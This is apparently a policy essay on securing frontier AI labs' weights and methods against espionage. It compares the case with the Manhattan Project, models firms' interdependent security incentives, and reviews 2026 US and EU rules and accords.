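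Both companies had trouble with insiders. Jeffrey Charlton, the resentful retired engineer who offered stealth documents for sale, had worked at Lockheed. In 1984 the FBI arrested Thomas Cavanagh, a Northrop engineer with heavy debts, after he tried to sell stealth documents to agents posing as Soviet officers. Noshir Gowadia, who had helped design the B-2's engine exhaust, later sold stealth know-how to China. Still, even with two competing companies, the government hid an aircraft in regular use for several years. This is only one case, and Soviet recruiters in the 1980s could no longer count on the sympathy that had brought in Fuchs and Hall.

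### How far the comparison with AI holds

The Manhattan Project shows that clearances, compartments and a remote site can fail against committed insiders, even in a single project. It doesn't show that several projects would have done better, since there were no rival private bomb projects to compare it with. If the same physicists had been split among four companies, there would probably have been about as many spies. But each company would have needed its own designers, so more people might have known how to build a bomb.

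An AI project should be easier to protect in some ways. No foreign government now has the following among American scientists that the Soviet Union had in the 1940s, so fewer people may volunteer to spy out of conviction. Money and a better job elsewhere are likelier motives, though a government can also pressure employees through relatives who live in its country.

Most of the other differences make AI harder to protect. Until the autumn of 1944, people at Los Alamos could leave the area only in emergencies, but AI engineers expect to live in cities and change employers. AI companies also earn money by letting the public use their models, while the atomic bomb had a single customer. Even a merged project would have to give up a great deal of income to become as closed as Los Alamos, where security still failed.

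Copying is also much easier. Historians estimate that spies passed the Soviet Union about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, while Ding alone uploaded more than 14,000 pages from Google. As plain text, 10,000 pages come to about 30 megabytes, which would take ten minutes to send out under a limit of 50 kilobytes a second. The Soviet Union then needed four years, scarce uranium and hundreds of thousands of workers to turn what it had stolen into a bomb. A state that stole a model's weights could start using them as soon as it had enough chips to run them.

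## Standards, shared facilities or merger: ways to raise the weakest project

OpenAI's staff warned about its security for years, yet in December 2026 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had fully reached SL3. This may be partly because a company pays the whole cost of better security but gets only part of the benefit. Two firms can therefore both stay badly protected, even though each would gain if both improved.

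Suppose two firms hold the same secret. Each has a 20% chance of leaking it in a given year and can cut that chance to 2% by paying 16 for an upgrade. If either firm leaks the secret, each loses 100, because whoever obtains it will compete with both. The table shows each firm's expected yearly cost, including the upgrade if it buys one.

| | Chance of a leak | Cost to a firm that upgrades | Cost to a firm that doesn't |
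|---|---|---|---|
| Neither upgrades | 36% | | 36 |
| One upgrades | 21.6% | 37.6 | 21.6 |
| Both upgrade | 4% | 20 | |

An upgrade helps only if the other firm doesn't leak the secret anyway. It cuts a firm's own risk of a leak by 18 percentage points, and the other firm keeps the secret 80% of the time without an upgrade and 98% of the time with one. Upgrading alone therefore saves 14.4, which is less than the price, so neither firm upgrades first. If the other firm has already upgraded, upgrading saves 17.6, which is more than the price. Both firms would prefer that both upgrade (bottom row), but they can stay without upgrades (top row) indefinitely.

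Kunreuther and Heal's *Interdependent Security* (2003) analyses this kind of problem using airlines that must decide whether to screen luggage. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 travelled from Malta via Frankfurt to the plane in London. In one example with two airlines, screening costs each airline 185. Screening is worth 200 to an airline if the other screens too, but only 180 if the other doesn't, so either both screen or neither does.

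The number of firms matters more for secrets than for luggage. A bomb destroys only one plane, so with ten airlines and the same risks, the first to screen would still pay up to 180.9. In a computer network, one infected machine can infect all the others. With the same figures, Kunreuther and Heal's formula for networks implies that the first of ten computer owners to buy protection would pay only about 77, and this amount approaches zero as the network grows. A leaked secret is more like a computer virus, since a single leak harms every firm that holds the secret. With five firms in the example above, the first to upgrade would save only 7.4.

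Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, worked out when investment by some participants leads the others to invest too. With two firms, one firm's upgrade is enough to get the other to upgrade, but with five, four must upgrade before the fifth finds it worthwhile.

All this assumes that each firm takes the others' choices as given. If a firm could upgrade openly and count on its rival to follow, it would go first and pay 20 instead of 36. But companies can't easily see how secure their rivals are, and each has good reason to hide the details from thieves. If trustworthy auditors told every firm whether the others had upgraded, security could improve even without penalties.

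Audits would not be enough if the upgrade were expensive. At a price of 25, both firms would be better off if both upgraded, since each firm's total cost would fall from 36 to 29. But each would do even better if only the other upgraded. If reaching SL3 is the cheap upgrade and SL5 the expensive one, mutual assurance might get companies to SL3 but not much further.

Differences between firms can also keep the weakest one from improving its security. If the upgrade costs one firm 12 and the other 20, the first always buys it and the second never does. The chance of a leak stays at 21.6%, almost all of it from the second firm, even though its upgrade would save the two firms a combined 35.3.

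A former OpenAI researcher quoted in *America's Superintelligence Project* thought the company's leaders knew that China could penetrate the company, but expected the government at most to "slap them on the wrist" and believed that better security might make them lose the race. He stressed that this was a guess.

### A rule, a subsidy or a common owner

If a regulator requires both firms to upgrade, each loses 20 instead of 36, so both have reason to welcome the rule. The loss may even be smaller than 20, because part of it comes from falling behind rivals while improving security, and a firm falls less far behind if its rivals have to slow down too.

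A subsidy can be much smaller than the cost of the upgrades. The government could pay one firm slightly more than 1.6, the difference between the price and what the firm saves by being the only one to upgrade. The other firm would then upgrade at its own expense. With five firms, the government would have to pay four of them in turn, about 23 in total, while the five upgrades cost 80. A fine of the same size on firms that haven't upgraded would also work. Kunreuther and Heal point out that firms that comply never pay the fine, whereas the government has to pay the subsidy.

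Another option is to make whoever causes a loss pay for the harm to others. This works well in theory, but someone has to prove where the loss began, which took many months of forensic work after the Pan Am bombing. Tracing the leak of a training method would be harder still if five companies knew it and someone mentioned it at a party. Insurance also has a weakness if two firms use different insurers, because neither insurer can do anything about the other firm's carelessness. A single insurer covering both could insist that both upgrade their security.

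A common owner would buy both upgrades without outside pressure, because it bears both firms' losses and the upgrades cost 32 but save 64. It would need control over the firms' security budgets, but it wouldn't have to combine their staff, computers or models. Common ownership can therefore improve the firms' incentives much as a merger would, without merging their work.

These sums leave out harm to the public. Suppose each upgrade costs 100 and a leak costs the public 1,000 on top of what the firms lose. The two upgrades would cost 200 and prevent an expected loss of about 384. A private owner of both firms would still refuse to buy them, since its own share of the saving is only 64. A private merger would make the firms consider harm to each other, but not harm to the public. A binding rule could address both kinds of harm, and so could a government that owned the merged project, unless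 it cared more about winning a race than about leaks.

### Five arrangements compared

Governments have several ways to apply these remedies, and they can combine them.

| Arrangement | Speed | Enforcement | Weak links that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding minimum standards | Six to 12 months to reach SL3 once the rules exist, and years for SL5 | Inspectors who can stop work at a company that fails | Anything the inspectors miss at any company |
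| Security supplied by the government | Quick for threat briefings, slower for vetting | Contracts, or a law that obliges companies to accept help | Companies that decline |
| Shared secure data centres | Years, if the sites are new | The operator controls the doors and networks | Offices, staff, copies kept elsewhere, and flaws in the shared site |
| One body trains models, many firms adapt and sell them | Probably years, since training has to move first | A ban on large training runs elsewhere | Every firm that receives a copy |
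| Full merger | Quick to announce, but joining the systems takes years | The project's own managers and its government overseers | Suppliers, insiders and former employees |

Binding standards can start soonest, because companies can follow RAND's plan for SL3 without waiting for new buildings or chips. Their effect depends heavily on inspection. If five firms each have a 20% risk of a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 67%. If all five cut their risk to 2%, that chance falls to 9.6%. But if each firm has a one-in-ten chance of fooling the inspectors and staying at 20%, it falls only to 17.6%. Fines alone may not be enough, since a rich company might pay them rather than comply.

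The inspectors' strongest threat is to suspend a project that fails inspection, which is more credible when there are several projects. A government can close the worst of five for three months and still have four at work. It would be very reluctant to suspend its only project, especially one it had created to beat China. Merging therefore removes the companies that could refuse to cooperate, but makes it harder for the government to discipline the project that remains. Officials would also have no competitor to compare it with, and fewer outside experts who could judge its security.

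A standard can require a company to stop foreign intelligence officers from recruiting its staff, but the company may not know how. The government can help by investigating people, sharing what it knows about particular spies and prosecuting leakers. But if accepting help is voluntary, the most careful companies may well sign up first, which would leave the weakest project no more secure than before.

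Shared data centres would protect model weights better than they would protect training methods. Suppose that each of four companies has a 4% yearly chance of losing its weights through its computers and a 1% chance through its staff. If all four move to one well-guarded site with a 1% yearly chance of being breached, and the staff risk stays the same, the chance that at least one company loses its weights falls from 18.4% to 4.9%. However, the chance that all four lose them in the same year rises from about 1 in 165,000 to about 1%. The move is a good trade if any of the four models would serve a thief equally well, but a worse one if each offers something different.

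The companies would also have to guard the computers that serve their customers. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects these to outnumber the computers used for training and worries that companies will protect them less. These computers hold the same weights, so a secure facility used only for training would leave copies outside it.

Davidson and Hadshar at Forethought suggest the fourth arrangement as a way to limit a single project's power. One central project would do only pre-training and safety testing. It would have to share access to models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would refine them and sell them more widely. Davidson still counts this as centralisation.

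The security of a central project that gives companies access to its model depends on the kind of access. If the project gives copies of its weights to five companies, six organisations hold them. At a 5% risk each, the chance that at least one loses them is 26.5%, higher than the 18.5% for four separate projects. If the companies can adapt the model only on the central project's own servers, the risk stays near 5%. As a compromise, the project could hand over copies of older models and keep the newest weights in one place.

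Davidson and Hadshar also suggest that, to stop one company from getting too far ahead, a government could require it to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. This would spread power, but it has the same difficulty, because every buyer would be another organisation from which the weights could be stolen. The harm would be small if open-weight models were already about as good as the models sold.

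### How much centralisation the advocates ask for

Aschenbrenner and *America's Superintelligence Project* both argue for government-led security, but neither case amounts simply to a call for merging the companies.

Aschenbrenner thinks AI companies could stop ordinary economic espionage by themselves if they copied firms that already keep secrets well, such as quantitative trading firms. Several people told him that an hour's conversation could give away a trading firm's entire advantage, yet these firms manage to keep it. He estimates that only dozens of people at an AI company need to know the details of any one breakthrough, few enough to vet and monitor closely.

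Aschenbrenner thinks private effort would fail if China made stealing the weights its top priority. A security expert told him that China could probably steal them even after a private crash programme, and that only "more or less, a government project" could bring the chance of theft below 10%. He therefore wants data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded as well as military bases, researchers who hold clearances and work in sealed rooms, and constant test attacks by the NSA or a similar body.

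This is a demand for government control of security, which would be compatible with having several companies. Aschenbrenner describes the present situation as a tragedy of the commons. Security that slows research by 10% may hurt one company against its competitors, but the country gains if every company accepts it. A binding rule would solve that problem. However, according to *America's Superintelligence Project*, he predicted that once national security agencies fully understood the stakes, proposals as drastic as nationalising the research would reach the president. The estimate behind his strongest claim comes from one unnamed expert, and Aschenbrenner says he can't properly describe what the necessary security would involve.

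Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI wrote *America's Superintelligence Project* after interviewing more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators and people who had run hacking operations for states. They go further than Aschenbrenner towards a single site, describing how a national project could work and saying it would need a new data centre with security built in from the start. The data centre might be on a gigawatt scale, and construction would need to begin within months. One former defence official they interviewed thought that if legislators knew how badly spies had compromised one of the companies, they would want to move the most sensitive research out of the companies.

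Harris and Harris say it isn't obvious whether the government should nationalise the companies outright or put them on contract. They also recommend measures that the United States could take immediately without a national project. So they prepare for a centralised project and think its security problems need solving whether or not anyone launches it.

Harris and Harris's most alarming evidence is hard to check. They say China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier company, and that insiders told them states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. If that was true, waiting several years for a new site would be very harmful, and the companies would need better protection in the meantime. Harris and Harris also want the project to work closely with operations that disrupt similar projects abroad, which would give China another reason to attack it.

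Writing for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar argue for keeping several projects and protecting them all. A government that wants to stop China from stealing weights, they reason, has good reason to secure every project that holds them. Setting high standards might be enough, since a company that expected huge profits from AI would find a way to comply if it had no other way to stay in business. New research might also make strong protection cheaper. They think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the choice between one project and several. They also suggest that companies should need a central body's approval before training significantly more capable models.

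Their argument depends on the prediction that the government would be able and willing to do this. By December 2026 it had offered companies help but had not required them to reach any particular security level.

### Rules and promises in force

Most current American commitments don't bind the companies, and those that do don't specify how secure their model weights must be.

| Measure | Binding on companies? | What it does about theft |
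|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Requires large developers to publish and follow a plan that covers unreleased weights |
| Presidential memorandum, June 2026 | No, it directs federal agencies | Offers security help to willing companies |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | Sets up audits, mainly of how models behave |
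| Pax Silica declaration, November 2026 | No, it commits governments | Promises stronger safeguards against theft |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | No, Anthropic chose it | Gives the company time to improve security |

The European duty covers both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on, and the EU can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaking it. But "adequate" could mean anything from SL2 to SL4, so the duty's effect depends on how strictly officials interpret the word. In California, a company must follow its published plan or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it writes the plan itself, so a weak company can comply by following a weak plan. The Californian law's future may also be uncertain, since the White House has issued executive orders to halt state regulation of AI, as National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*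 notes.

The same article describes an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order sets up classified tests of how well models can hack and a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government. It may not be read as authorising compulsory licences or permits for AI models, so a regulator would need another law to stop an insecure company's training runs.

Three days later Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which comes closest to Davidson and Hadshar's idea of security supplied by the government. It gave the defence and energy departments, the intelligence chief and the NSA 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, test attacks, help with vetting staff, joint research that companies can't do alone, and better protection for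 data centres. According to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, the Justice Department said when prosecutors charged Alfozan that the case supported a presidential memorandum on safeguarding American advances in the field, which may be the same memorandum.

The memorandum also orders a plan for highly secure AI computing facilities, but these are for the government's national security work and need funding from Congress. They would become shared data centres of the kind compared above only if companies could also train their own models there.

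The government has more power over companies that want to sell to it. Under the memorandum, agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate its policies. Those policies include rigorous security testing of the AI that agencies use. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), eight leading AI companies agreed in May to put their systems on the military's classified networks. Agencies could make such contracts conditional on better security throughout the company. The current policy covers only the systems the government uses, not other copies of the same models.

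The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's new name for AI, covers the right companies but says little about theft. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control, which deal with what a model might do rather than who might steal it. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and a board committee oversees them all.

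Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates the companies accepted for this work at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will introduce internal controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting to review their compliance.

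Trump called the accord morally binding. It carries no penalties, and companies don't have to publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. It also doesn't name a common auditor or a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. These gaps make the audits much less useful for security. In the two-firm example, a firm upgrades if it can trust that the other has upgraded, but it learns nothing from a private report to the other firm's board, and little from two reports that use different tests.

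The accord could still become more useful. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could add weight protection to what their auditors check. The accord also acknowledges that governments may eventually want to turn its measures into law. A government task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of 4 October, which is around the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

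In the Pax Silica declaration, part of an American-led effort to protect AI supply chains, allied governments promise stronger safeguards against the theft of sensitive AI technology that could give someone a military or intelligence advantage. Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* reports that they will set up working groups on weaknesses in the supply chain. The promise could help improve security at suppliers and among staff outside the United States, such as Google DeepMind's in London, but each government would still have to turn it into rules for companies.

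Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model is the clearest case of a company paying for security before its rivals do. The company told the Financial Times, according to ynet, that protecting the most advanced models from states was a national security challenge. In the two-firm example, neither firm would upgrade first if the upgrade cost 16. Anthropic may have gone first because it finds the upgrade cheaper than its rivals do, gives more weight to public harm, or expects the others to follow. If they don't, a thief can still try to steal a model of similar quality from one of them.
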